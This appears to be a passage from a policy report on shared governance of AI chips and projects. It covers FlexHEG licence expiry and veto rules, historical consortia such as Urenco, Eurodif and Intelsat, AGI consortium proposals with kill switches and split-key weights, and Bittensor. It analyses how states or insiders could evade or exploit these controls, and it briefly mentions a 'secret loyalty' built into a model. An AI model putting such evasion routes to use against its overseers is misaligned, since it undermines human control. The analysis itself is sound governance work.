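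The drawback is that nobody can tighten the rules without the consent of the approver least worried about AI. Adding approvers slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one of them isn't worried at all. In the second part of the study, Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring fewer signatures for small adjustments, such as changing a number within a fixed range. Approvers could then move a training limit between, say, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP without renegotiating everything else. But a majority that wanted looser rules could raise the limit straight to 10^27, so the approvers would have to treat the top of the range as the real limit.

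Expiry makes operators install new rules. Without it, an operator who disliked a stricter version could keep the old one. Even if chips reported their version and could never go back to an older one, a state could wait until everyone else had installed the stricter rules and then do one last training run that those rules forbid. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions might last only a month, so that engineers could fix bugs quickly.

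The chips lock if the approvers merely fail to agree by the deadline, so any approver can threaten to let the deadline pass.

### The secret extension

Letting some of the approvers extend the old rules removes much of that threat. In the simplest version, one signature is enough to extend them, so the chips lock only if every approver refuses.

But then a single approver can cheat. Suppose new research shows that a certain kind of training is dangerous, and all the approvers sign rules that ban it. One of them also secretly signs an extension of the old rules and installs it in some of its own data centres. The extension is valid, and the chips there cannot detect that newer rules exist.

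Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies. If an extension requires a majority, the cheat needs accomplices. Chips could also prove to the other approvers which rules they are running, though a government could claim that some of its chips had gone missing in transit and move them to a hidden site. Their most ambitious remedy, whose details still need research, is to keep each approver's private key inside a FlexHEG unit that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two sets of rules for the same period. A state able to break into FlexHEG units to free its chips could presumably break into this one as well.

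### Baselines and ratchets

Instead of locking, a chip with expired rules could fall back to a permanent baseline of minimum rules. The baseline would always allow small clusters and perhaps workloads approved in advance to run. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. If most ordinary uses could continue, the approvers might not need extensions, and states might accept majority voting because losing a vote would harm them less.

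But the approvers couldn't force anyone to install a correction to the baseline. If an operator found a way to make one large cluster look like hundreds of small ones, the trick would work for the life of the chips, and the operator would have a reason to let the ordinary rules expire. The right level for the baseline is also hard to choose. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little for the approvers to control, while a very strict one is hardly better than none. Aarne and Petrie expect baselines to be too difficult for early versions of FlexHEG.

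A ratchet allows the rules to become looser but never stricter. The easiest way to build one is to make updates voluntary, because owners will install only those that give them more freedom. Owners then don't have to fear that a future government will add abusive rules. But the approvers can't tighten the rules when they learn of a new danger, and a state that bargains for an unwise exemption keeps it permanently.

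Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet might suit a world that had just suffered a serious AI accident. States could first ban all large workloads on the new chips, then permit them one type at a time. But better algorithms would gradually make the workloads below the limit more dangerous, and nobody could lower the limit in response.

### One refusal in a group of three

Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, have 60%, 30% and 10% of the chips, and the current rules expire on 31 March. A and B want to require a safety test before any training run above 10^26 FLOP, but C refuses to sign.

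If the rule requires unanimity and allows no extension, every chip locks on 1 April, including C's. A loses six times as much computing power as C, so C can probably hold out longer. A and B may have to drop the test or pay C to accept it. C has the same bargaining power whether or not its objection is sincere.

If any two blocs can extend the old rules, A and B do so and all the chips keep running. C has still prevented the test, but it can't stop anyone's work. Only two blocs acting together can now threaten a shutdown. A and B could refuse an extension to force a concession from C, but that would shut down their own 90% of the world's chips along with C's 10%.

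With a baseline, if there is no extension, frontier training stops everywhere on 1 April, but small clusters and approved models keep running. C can therefore delay A's next model but can't shut down the approved models that A's hospitals use.

| Arrangement | Frontier training after C refuses | Approved everyday uses | Who can cause a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, no extension | Stops | Stop | Any one bloc |
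| Extension by two of three | Continues under old rules | Continue | Any two blocs |
| Baseline, no extension | Stops | Continue | Any one bloc, for frontier work only |

C blocks the safety test under all three arrangements. An approver who likes the current rules does best when those rules stay in force by default. If the default is a shutdown, whoever can go longest without the chips has the advantage.

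### The state that frees its own chips

The threat is much worse if C has secretly found a way to disable the rules on its own chips. It can then refuse to sign anything, wait for A's and B's chips to lock, and run frontier AI alone, which the scheme was meant to prevent. If C's tenth of the world's chips amounts to 100,000 H100s, it could train a 10^26 FLOP model every month while the others negotiated.

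A baseline wouldn't help much, since A and B would keep their everyday services but only C could do frontier training. Letting two of the three approve an extension is better because A and B can keep working, but they would be under the old limits, and C could veto any loosening that would let them keep up.

They couldn't easily expel C either. Petrie and Aarne would allow an update to change the list of approvers, but under unanimity C would have to sign its own removal. If two blocs could remove the third without its consent, each would have to worry that the other two might remove it.

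A simple model in Aarne and Petrie shows how this affects the temptation to cheat. Two rivals each value keeping the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at 1.5. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that ruins both sides, is worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the first to cheat wins any other race with probability p, the expected value of cheating is

1.5 × 0.9 × p = 1.35p.

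Cheating is worthwhile if this value is more than 1, which requires p to be above about 74%. If the other side notices quickly and can respond with its own chips, p might be close to 50%, which gives a value of about 0.68. If the other side's chips are locked, p might be 90%, which gives about 1.2.

The numbers are only illustrative. Aarne and Petrie also acknowledge that states would probably rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which makes cheating more tempting than the model suggests. They conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable. Each side would prove that it was following the rules but keep the ability to abandon them if the other cheated. But both sides would then have many unrestricted chips ready for a sudden race.

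*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a compromise called a binding commitment. Each party irrevocably locks its own chips to the agreed rules for a fixed period. The parties promise to renew some time before the period ends, so if one fails to renew, the others are warned while its chips are still bound. Nobody can shut down anyone else's chips. But once the commitment expires, a party no longer needs anyone's consent, so this would only delay a state that wanted to run frontier AI alone.

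### Whether the veto is the point

Some people would regard a stoppage as the system working properly. Aarne and Petrie set out the argument that frontier AI could affect the survival of everyone on Earth, so it should go ahead only if all the major parties consent. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a world in which signatories hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its keys. Finke calls this "more favorable" than relying, as most treaties do, on sanctions and reputation.

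The case for letting one keyholder stop everything is strongest for those who already want a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes a halt that might last for decades. It argues that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so the limits should be set well below the danger point. On that view, losing some years of progress to an unnecessary stoppage is better than risking catastrophe through an unwise approval.

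Critics warn of paralysis, because rivals would have to keep agreeing on new rules for a technology that changes every few months. They also warn of blackmail, because the approver with the fewest chips has the least to lose from a shutdown, and of rule by the most risk-tolerant member, who can block any new restriction. This last problem applies to a system that keeps the old rules when members disagree, while paralysis and blackmail do the most harm in a system that shuts down. A designer can reduce one set of problems only by accepting more of the other.

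Finke argues that governments prefer agreements they can leave, and are more likely to violate one that restricts their sovereignty too much. He recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A state bound by FlexHEG could leave only by making new chips without it, which gives the others time to react. But having no faster way to leave also gives a state that badly wants to do so a strong reason to attack the hardware.

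When a treaty limiting AI expires, the limit usually disappears, so a government that wants more AI can wait. Finke points out that companies could spend the time preparing to expand and lobbying against renewal. FlexHEG chips instead lock when their rules expire, so waiting favors a government that wants less AI.

The UN Security Council shows how much such defaults matter. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The panel closed a month later, when its mandate expired. The sanctions had no end date, so they stayed in force, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

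The Council also doesn't treat a permanent member's abstention or absence as a veto; the member has to vote against the resolution. That rule would have saved the IACR's election. Chips can't safely use it, because an owner who controls what data reaches a chip could block a signed objection. A chip therefore has to treat a missing signature as a refusal, whatever the reason it's missing.

### Stopping or carrying on

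Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stops when something goes wrong and fail-open if it carries on. A bank vault should stay locked in a power cut, but a fire exit should open. AI chips do some jobs that should stop when something goes wrong and others that should carry on.

Frontier training should normally fail closed. Operators save the model regularly, so they can resume after a dispute, and nobody depends yet on a model that is still being trained. The main risk comes from countries outside the agreement. If a frontier data centre takes as little as four months to build, a stoppage much longer than that could let an outsider with enough chips catch up.

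Hospitals need the opposite. A baseline that exempts small clusters would help a hospital with its own machines, but not one that rents AI from a cloud company, because the company's cluster is large. A hospital that rents would need an exemption for the particular model it uses, with a cap on the number of copies.

Scher and Thiergart point out that unplugging a whole data centre would also stop any important non-AI work there, so they recommend keeping AI and non-AI work apart. For the same reason, hospital AI should run on different chips from frontier work, so that keyholders can refuse frontier work without interrupting hospital AI.

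Slowing all chips equally is a poor substitute. At 1% of normal speed, as in RAND's offline licensing, a hospital with 100 chips would have the computing power of one, while a company with a million would still have the computing power of 10,000.

An emergency could be a reason to keep the chips running or to shut them down. In a pandemic or a major cyberattack, people may need the chips more than usual. If someone has seized a cluster, the other keyholders need the cluster's permission to expire as soon as possible. If the rules last three months and the chips need no other licence, whoever seized the cluster could use it for nearly three months.

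The rules and the permission to run large workloads should therefore expire separately. The rules could last for months, while each large workload would also need a licence lasting a week or less. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence specify the oldest version of the rules it accepts, so short licences would also bring in urgent rule changes quickly. Frequent renewal is a burden for operators who keep their chips off the internet, but a data diode, which is a one-way link, could deliver licences without letting the model's weights out. Petrie suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them in on a storage device if the network fails.

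For the remaining disputes and accidents, a majority of keyholders could have a limited power to extend existing licences. In the three-bloc example, any two blocs might be able to add two weeks, at most twice, for workloads that all three had already approved. That would give the blocs four weeks to restore a lost key or settle a dispute. A bloc that had seized a cluster would still need a second bloc to sign each extension.

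## Urenco, Eurodif and Intelsat: joint ownership by several states

Governments shared control of sensitive technology through joint ownership long before anyone proposed shared keys for AI chips. Two European consortia, Urenco and Eurodif, enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. A third consortium, Intelsat, ran the first global network of communications satellites. In each, several states paid for the equipment in return for votes or shares. How much control those rights gave a state depended largely on where the equipment was and who knew how to build it.

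### Urenco: a veto for each government

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most nuclear power stations need 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. A gas centrifuge raises the proportion by spinning uranium gas very fast, and the same machines can produce uranium for either purpose. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were all developing centrifuges in the 1960s, and in March 1970 they signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo to combine their work (English text in UK government, *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland*, 1971).

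The treaty leaves the building and running of plants to jointly owned companies, in which each country has the right to an equal share. A Joint Committee of the three governments supervises them. Each government has one vote, and every decision must be unanimous. The companies need the committee's approval to:

- send the technology outside the three countries or license anyone to use it there;
- export equipment or enriched uranium;
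- change who owns the companies;
- choose the site of a major plant.

In keyholder terms, this is a 3-of-3 rule, so any one government can block a request. The veto applies only to changes, so a plant keeps running while the committee disagrees. An order to stop it would also need three votes. One government can therefore prevent a sale to Brazil, for example, but can't shut down its partners' plants. If chips needed a new licence every week under the same rule, one government could stop them all by refusing to renew it.

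The treaty also protects each country's supply. The companies must try to fill every order from customers in the three countries. If an order requires a new plant that the companies can't fully pay for, they must still fill it once the customer's government or local firms cover the shortfall. In return, no government may exploit centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A government that wants to start its own commercial research programme must first offer it to the companies, which have four months to accept.

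All three countries came to have an enrichment plant on their own territory and engineers who understood it, so any of them could leave with that knowledge. The treaty allowed withdrawal on a year's notice after ten years in force, so the earliest exit date was July 1982. A departing state would still have to protect secrets, accept safeguards and not help any country without nuclear weapons to get them. The treaty provides for arbitration of disputes, but any party can refuse it on security grounds.

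If West Germany had taken over its plant to make weapons, its partners could not have stopped the centrifuges by voting. The treaty relied on inspectors to detect such a breach, and the partners would then have needed diplomatic or military pressure to end it.

No such break has happened. Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear organisation that inspects plants on the continent, in 2020, but the Almelo treaty predates Britain's membership and continued after it left. Verdragenbank's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1970), the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's register, shows no termination date. Laka's *URENCO 1970‒2020* (2020) describes Urenco as a major supplier after 50 years, though with a shrinking order book. But the three owners have been allies throughout, so their record is weak evidence that unanimity would work among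 rivals.

### Sealed centrifuges and stolen designs

Urenco later let other countries use its centrifuges without learning how to make them. The United States agreed to host a plant under the 1992 Treaty of Washington, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012). France followed with the Treaty of Cardiff in 2005. According to the UK government's text, the French company Areva intended to use Urenco's process, and the two companies had set up a joint venture for centrifuge research.

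The operators of these newer plants receive the centrifuges as "black boxes". They can run the machines and sell the uranium, but they don't get the designs. Areva owned half of the company that developed the centrifuges, yet the operator of its own plant had no right to open them. An enclave would similarly let the borrower of an AI model use it without reading its weights.

By then the original designs had leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He saw secret centrifuge designs there and translated some of them from German. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and the names of suppliers. Pakistan built an enrichment plant and, in 1998, tested nuclear weapons. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

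The Joint Committee could block any transfer that a government or company proposed, but this veto could not stop Khan's theft. Joint ownership probably made the theft easier, because the partners had pooled their research, which put German designs in Amsterdam. An AI consortium that lets engineers from every member country handle its model would run the same risk and would have to secure more offices.

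### Eurodif: shares in a plant on French soil

Eurodif, founded in 1973, kept its technology in one country. Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain financed a single plant in southern France and were to buy their enriched uranium from it. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* explains that partners who don't operate a plant have little chance to copy its technology or divert its uranium, and that France had no reason to divert fuel to a secret programme because it already had nuclear weapons. The article adds that co-ownership was supposed to assure the other partners of a supply.

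French law alone governed Eurodif's plant, whereas Urenco operated under an international treaty. The foreign partners also had no access to the enrichment technology. Arms Control Today notes that this made it hard for them to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new methods. Keyholders who can't inspect a training run would have the same difficulty deciding whether to approve it.

Iran's shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build Eurodif's enrichment plant. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the plant's output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment. The plant opened in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution, and the new government cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Its leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, had no interest in nuclear power at first.

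The two countries then argued over money for more than a decade. Iran wanted its loan back with interest, while France demanded compensation for the enrichment services that Iran had ordered and cancelled. They settled at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in total, 60% more than it had lent, but American prices had more than doubled since 1974.

By the time of the settlement, Iran had changed its mind and wanted the uranium. France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was under Western sanctions by then. It still owned part of Sofidif, a French-Iranian company with a 25% stake in Eurodif, but Eurodif never delivered any uranium to Iran.

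Iran gave up its supply in 1979, and France refused to restore it in the 1990s. The refusal is more relevant to AI. Iran had no plant, no technology and no customers who depended on it, and it had already paid its money, so it had nothing to withhold. It sued and eventually recovered the loan, but not the fuel.

Iranian officials have since cited Eurodif as proof that the country must enrich uranium itself. Iran's early centrifuges came from Khan's network, so a design stolen from Urenco helped Iran do without Eurodif. A consortium that cuts off a member may push that member to build its own system outside the other members' control.

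### Intelsat: votes that followed use

In the early 1960s, the United States could have built a satellite network alone. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, raised $200 million and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed an agreement. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, examines why the US government chose to share the network.

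The US government wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It needed some foreign cooperation in any case. Other countries had to build ground stations or allow American companies to build them, and an international body allocated the radio frequencies, with one vote for each nation.

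The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the law. Each member's votes depended on its expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic. The estimate also counted long-distance domestic calls, which helped the United States because of places like Hawaii and Guam. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%.

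The United States could therefore decide ordinary matters alone and block anything. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. The United States could then proceed with those three countries alone, so the Europeans could delay a launch by two months but couldn't prevent it. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

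This falling threshold is an unusual way to avoid deadlock. It gives a minority time to object and find allies, but prevents it from delaying the project indefinitely. A similar rule might suit routine licences for AI chips, but a usurper could exploit it by waiting 60 days for the threshold to fall.

American control did not last. European countries had accepted the interim terms on condition that the members would negotiate permanent ones, because everyone expected the US lead in technology to shrink. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. COMSAT's role as manager ended in 1979, after a transition period. Each country had one vote in a new assembly, while a smaller board with votes based on investment handled daily business.

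No army could reach Intelsat's satellites in orbit, but COMSAT controlled them in the early years. The United States also had a monopoly on the rockets that launched them. The other members owned their ground stations, which they needed to use the satellites. They also had free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Several countries later built domestic and regional satellite systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden but the permanent ones allowed.

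Competition ended the arrangement. Regional satellites took customers from Intelsat in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took most telephone calls in the 1990s. With the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to subsidise a shared network for the sake of its reputation. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

| | Urenco | Eurodif | Intelsat until 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical possession | Each government had a plant on its territory | France | COMSAT ran the satellites; members owned ground stations |
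| Veto | Any of the three, over exports, licences, owners and sites | France in practice, through its law and territory | The United States; the Europeans together on some decisions |
| Who could leave with the technology | Any of the three, with a year's notice | Only France had it | Any member able to use the shared technical data |
| Political break | None between the owners | Iran cancelled in 1979, and France later refused to supply it | None; competition weakened the system |

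### An Intelsat for AI

MacAskill and Hadshar propose early Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can match the best human experts at almost any mental work with economic value. They argue mainly that the United States would have to find any such project attractive, and that Intelsat gave the country control while giving its allies some influence. Intelsat also shows that a small group can agree quickly if it postpones the hardest questions.

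MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that an AGI project would differ from Intelsat in several ways. AGI would matter far more to armed forces than satellites did, so governments might be less willing to share it. Private companies own almost all of the chips, whereas governments developed much of the early satellite technology. But the United States depends on Dutch and Taiwanese companies for AI chips, which gives those allies more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964. They leave open whether a single AGI project is a good idea.

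A later note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the model into a draft treaty. The treaty's nine founders would be the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that supply parts of the chip industry (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would agree not to train models above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

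The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. The treaty would reserve 10% for countries that obey the limit on training and sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies. Companies would get profits but no votes. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

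The requirement for six founders could be all that stops the United States from deciding alone. If companies bought all 23% of the shares on offer and the treaty counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes. That is 67.5%, enough to pass a two-thirds test by itself, but it would still need five other founders.

The draft lists the choice of company, deployment, the release of weights and limits on the model's goals as major decisions. The list omits how the project divides its computing power, but a treaty meant to prevent a seizure of power should probably require six founders to approve that as well.

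Unlike Intelsat, the proposal would back the votes with physical controls. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founders' countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, with six of the nine parts needed for decryption. The Five Eyes countries would hold only five parts, so they could not decrypt the model alone. The other eight founders could decrypt it without the United States, which Washington might not accept.

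Forethought's proposal includes kill switches and expiring licences to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once AGI exists. The kill switches are weaker because, unlike the licences, they depend on a signal that whoever holds the building can block. A milder version would let each founder destroy only its own share of the chips, which would leave the American half intact.

Timing is another weakness. Intelsat's members replaced the interim terms after nine years, and the United States accepted a smaller share of the votes partly because it still needed other countries. The draft AGI treaty would allow its interim terms to last until five years after AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then, a country with a majority of the votes and control of superhuman AI might no longer need other countries, and could refuse to give up anything.

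### MAGIC: one facility for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) go much further. They propose a single institution, MAGIC, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and a ban on training runs above a set size everywhere else. Member states would make cloud companies enforce the ban. MAGIC would first develop safer versions of existing models, then expand their abilities slowly, and stop if it could not show that they were safe. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medical treatments.

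The suggested limit outside MAGIC is 10^24 FLOP. At the rate used in the metering example, 1,000 H100 chips would reach it in about a month, so members would have to watch thousands of ordinary companies. Volunteers linked by the internet have already trained a model with nearly half that much compute. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as algorithms improve, which would make enforcement even harder.

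MAGIC's computers would be in one highly secure facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. This resembles Eurodif, which had one plant on one host's territory and many members entitled to its output. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that wide participation conflicts with security, so most members might have no access to the research. They mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. They don't propose a voting rule or say what the members could do if the host country, or a larger power that occupied it, kept the facility for itself.

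The paper also leaves aside whether governments would agree to the ban. Its historical examples are the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer and the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Neither required rival states to operate a dangerous machine together.

### Checks inside one government's project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government alone. It recommends seven features, including protected channels for staff to raise concerns, independent estimates of risk, research into verifying treaties, and limits on using AI to speed up AI research. The two that bear most directly on consent are a board with legal power over the project and a set of rules for pausing it.

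The board would vote at fixed checkpoints: before training starts, after the main stage of training, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and before the model gets access to further systems or more computing power. Continuing past each checkpoint would need a supermajority. Stopping would be much easier, since any member of the technical staff could briefly halt a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The President could also order a halt.

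A joint project could adopt the same imbalance by letting one partner pause work for a few days but requiring several to agree before work resumes or continues past a checkpoint. The checkpoint before internal use is especially valuable because a leader planning a coup would want to use the model before anyone outside the project knew about it.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board roughly the way the United States fills its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The President nominates that board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If the AGI board had the same limits and needed four votes out of five, a president would have to persuade at least one member from outside their own party. But the board's power would come from an act of Congress, and it would hold no keys, so a president who ignored the law would still control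 the data centre.

The report leaves the wider problem of concentrated power out of its scope, but it recommends having a plan for responding to a coup from within the project. The response might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, so the plan only helps if the people who control the shutdown and the soldiers aren't the ones attempting the coup.

This report also conflicts with the Intelsat plan. Hastings-Woodhouse would cut the data centres off from outside networks to keep out spies, which rules out a remote off-switch, so the President's order would have to go through a designated person on site. Foreign partners would need their own representatives there, or chips that stop automatically when a licence expires.

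### EuroHPC and the AI gigafactories

Europe already has jointly owned supercomputers, built by the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) with money from the EU and participating countries. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, groups EuroHPC with an American programme that also pools public computing power for broad access.

The EU is now extending the scheme to "AI gigafactories", data centres large enough to train and run very large models. The Council of the European Union's November 2025 draft, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, describes facilities with more than 100,000 advanced chips, compared with 25,000 in the scheme's largest existing computers. Each would cost roughly €3–5 billion. According to the draft, the next generation of frontier models is expected to need facilities on this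 scale. EU governments adopted the legislation on 16 January 2026, and it was due to take effect four days later (Bonini, 2026, *EU Council paves way for the creation of artificial intelligence gigafactory*).

Consortia of companies, possibly with public bodies, would build and operate the EU's AI gigafactories. The EU could contribute by buying computing time in advance, worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. If the equipment cost €4 billion, that would be at most €680 million. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) says the EU will pass its share of that time to European startups.

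The rules also restrict who may own and supply a gigafactory. Open Future reports a "majority ownership" rule for the consortia and a ban on high-risk suppliers. The European Parliament wanted to exclude companies from non-participating countries unless the European Commission made an exception. It also wanted to reserve some computing time for small companies and EU-funded research.

These arrangements govern who pays, who may join and who gets computing time, but they don't require several governments to approve a large workload. An operator with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a month. The EU would own some of the machine's time but could not veto how the rest was used. The operator would still have to obey ordinary law, including the AI Act, but a government could learn of a breach only after the run had started.

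The November draft allows a gigafactory to be spread over several countries only if one of its sites is large enough to count as a gigafactory on its own. The country hosting that site would therefore have a complete frontier-scale cluster on its territory. The rule makes sense for efficient training, but it removes most of the protection that splitting a cluster could provide.

The EU could also use the same public contracts to set stronger conditions, by refusing to buy computing time from a gigafactory unless its chips required licences from several countries to run the largest jobs. With up to 17% of the cost at stake, many operators might agree, though they would have to wait for chips that can enforce such licences.

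### Whether one project would hold too much power

A joint project meant to stop anyone from running frontier AI alone could become the only organisation able to run it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, tentatively concludes that merging Western projects is probably harmful for this reason.

Rival companies have the skill to examine each other's systems and a motive to expose misconduct. They also compete to sell their best models, which spreads advanced AI among many customers. A single project would face neither pressure. Someone inside it could more easily keep the most capable model for private use or build a secret loyalty into a model, because fewer independent experts would be able to notice. Hadshar and Davidson also expect a single American project to become closely tied to the White House, whose attention would otherwise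 be divided among several companies.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme outcome. If AI began to improve itself very rapidly, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, without anyone having chosen it.

One reply is that power may become concentrated anyway, because a single company could pull far ahead of its rivals or the US government could take over the leading laboratories. A project with several owners would be somewhat more restrained than either. This reply is more persuasive the more likely those outcomes seem, and Hadshar and Davidson dispute that a single project is inevitable.

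Forethought's 2026 note also argues that member countries would insist on checks because each would fear the others. It adds that few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a group is less likely to want to be one than a leader picked at random. But the median leader decides only when votes are divided fairly equally among members. Under the note's proposal, an American president with 52% of the votes would decide most questions, and the other leaders' good intentions would matter only for major decisions.

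A third reply is to limit what the project does. It could train the basic model and let competing companies adapt and sell it, while the treaty barred it from political lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson consider these limits useful but weaker than real competition. A powerful project could drop a policy that had become inconvenient, whereas companies have to compete. The same criticism applies to votes on a board, which is a good reason to put some of the keys and chips beyond the project's reach.

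Security is harder to judge, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend and could spend more on each, but would also be a more attractive target. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* argues that a multilateral project might find it impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make it a bad idea. Khan's theft supports this concern, since he got access to the designs through a subcontractor.

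### Where the uranium comparison fails

A consortium can share enriched uranium only by dividing it among its members, but it could give every member a complete copy of a model's weights at almost no extra cost. A reactor also needs new fuel every year or two, which gives the supplier lasting influence over the customer, while a copied model keeps working until whoever has it chooses to replace it.

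Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure how far a plant has enriched it, and detect a missing tonne from the accounts. They cannot detect a copied file this way, because the original is still there. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors would also find no physical trace in a data centre showing whether its computations had been permitted.

Model weights are more like the centrifuge designs. Urenco still had its designs after Khan copied them, and no treaty could erase what he had learned. But Pakistan needed years, a factory and thousands of precisely made centrifuges to turn the designs into enriched uranium. Someone with a copy of a model needs only enough chips to run it, and might start the same day.

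The chips are like the enrichment plant, and inspectors can count them. Much of the Almelo treaty could therefore apply to chips, including unanimous consent for exports, new sites and changes of ownership. Its withdrawal rules would work badly for model weights. They would require a departing country to keep protecting secret documents, but a country that left an AI consortium could secretly run a copy of the model, and its former partners could not reliably confirm that it had deleted every copy.

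Copying the model could also protect a small member from being shut out by its partners, as Iran was, because it could run its own copy on its own chips. But a member that can do this can run the model without anyone's consent. Splitting the decryption key among the members removes both that power and the protection. Under a six-of-nine rule, the other eight could expel one member and keep running the model. The expelled member could not run it with its share of the key alone, just as Iran's shares in Eurodif did not get it enriched uranium.

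## Bittensor and other token-governed compute networks

A consortium keeps its most valuable equipment in a few places, so its members have to agree on who controls it. Bittensor and similar projects try to avoid this problem by having no central equipment and instead linking many separate owners' chips over the internet. Nobody is meant to be in charge. Bittensor pays the chip owners in a cryptocurrency that also gives its holders influence over the network.

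Token-governed compute networks have a motive close to that of distributed control. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, write that "whoever controls the largest clusters controls the frontier". A licensing scheme leaves the large cluster in place and lets several parties block its use, whereas these networks are meant to make the large cluster unnecessary.

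### How a job runs on Bittensor

Bittensor consists of subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as generating text, storing data or training a model. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), 128 subnets were active in March 2026, with up to 256 participants each. The network's currency, TAO, was worth about $3.4 billion in total.

Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how a job runs:

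1. The subnet's creator decides what the task is and how to score it.
2. Miners do the task on their own chips.
3. Validators test the miners' work and give each miner a score.
4. At regular intervals, software on Bittensor's blockchain (a shared record kept by many computers) combines the scores and pays out new tokens. Miners get 41%, validators 41% and the subnet's owner 18%.

A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake, the tokens that it and its supporters have deposited. Suppose three validators have 60%, 30% and 10% of a subnet's stake. If the smallest gives a friend's work a score of 1 and the others give it 0.2, the software cuts the 1 to 0.2, because validators with most of the stake scored it no higher. This protects the subnet from a dishonest minority, but it also lets anyone with more than half the stake decide what counts as good work. If the largest validator gives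 an excellent miner 0.2 and the other two give it 0.8, the software cuts their scores to 0.2 as well, and those two validators earn less for having disagreed.

The subnets also compete with each other for new Bittensor tokens. Until February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide these tokens among the subnets. Each subnet now has its own token, and its share of the new Bittensor tokens rises or falls as traders buy and sell the subnet's token.

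### Training a model with strangers

Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections, came from Bittensor's Subnet 3, which the company Covenant AI ran. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the company needed a way to deal with participants who did no work or tried to spoil the model.

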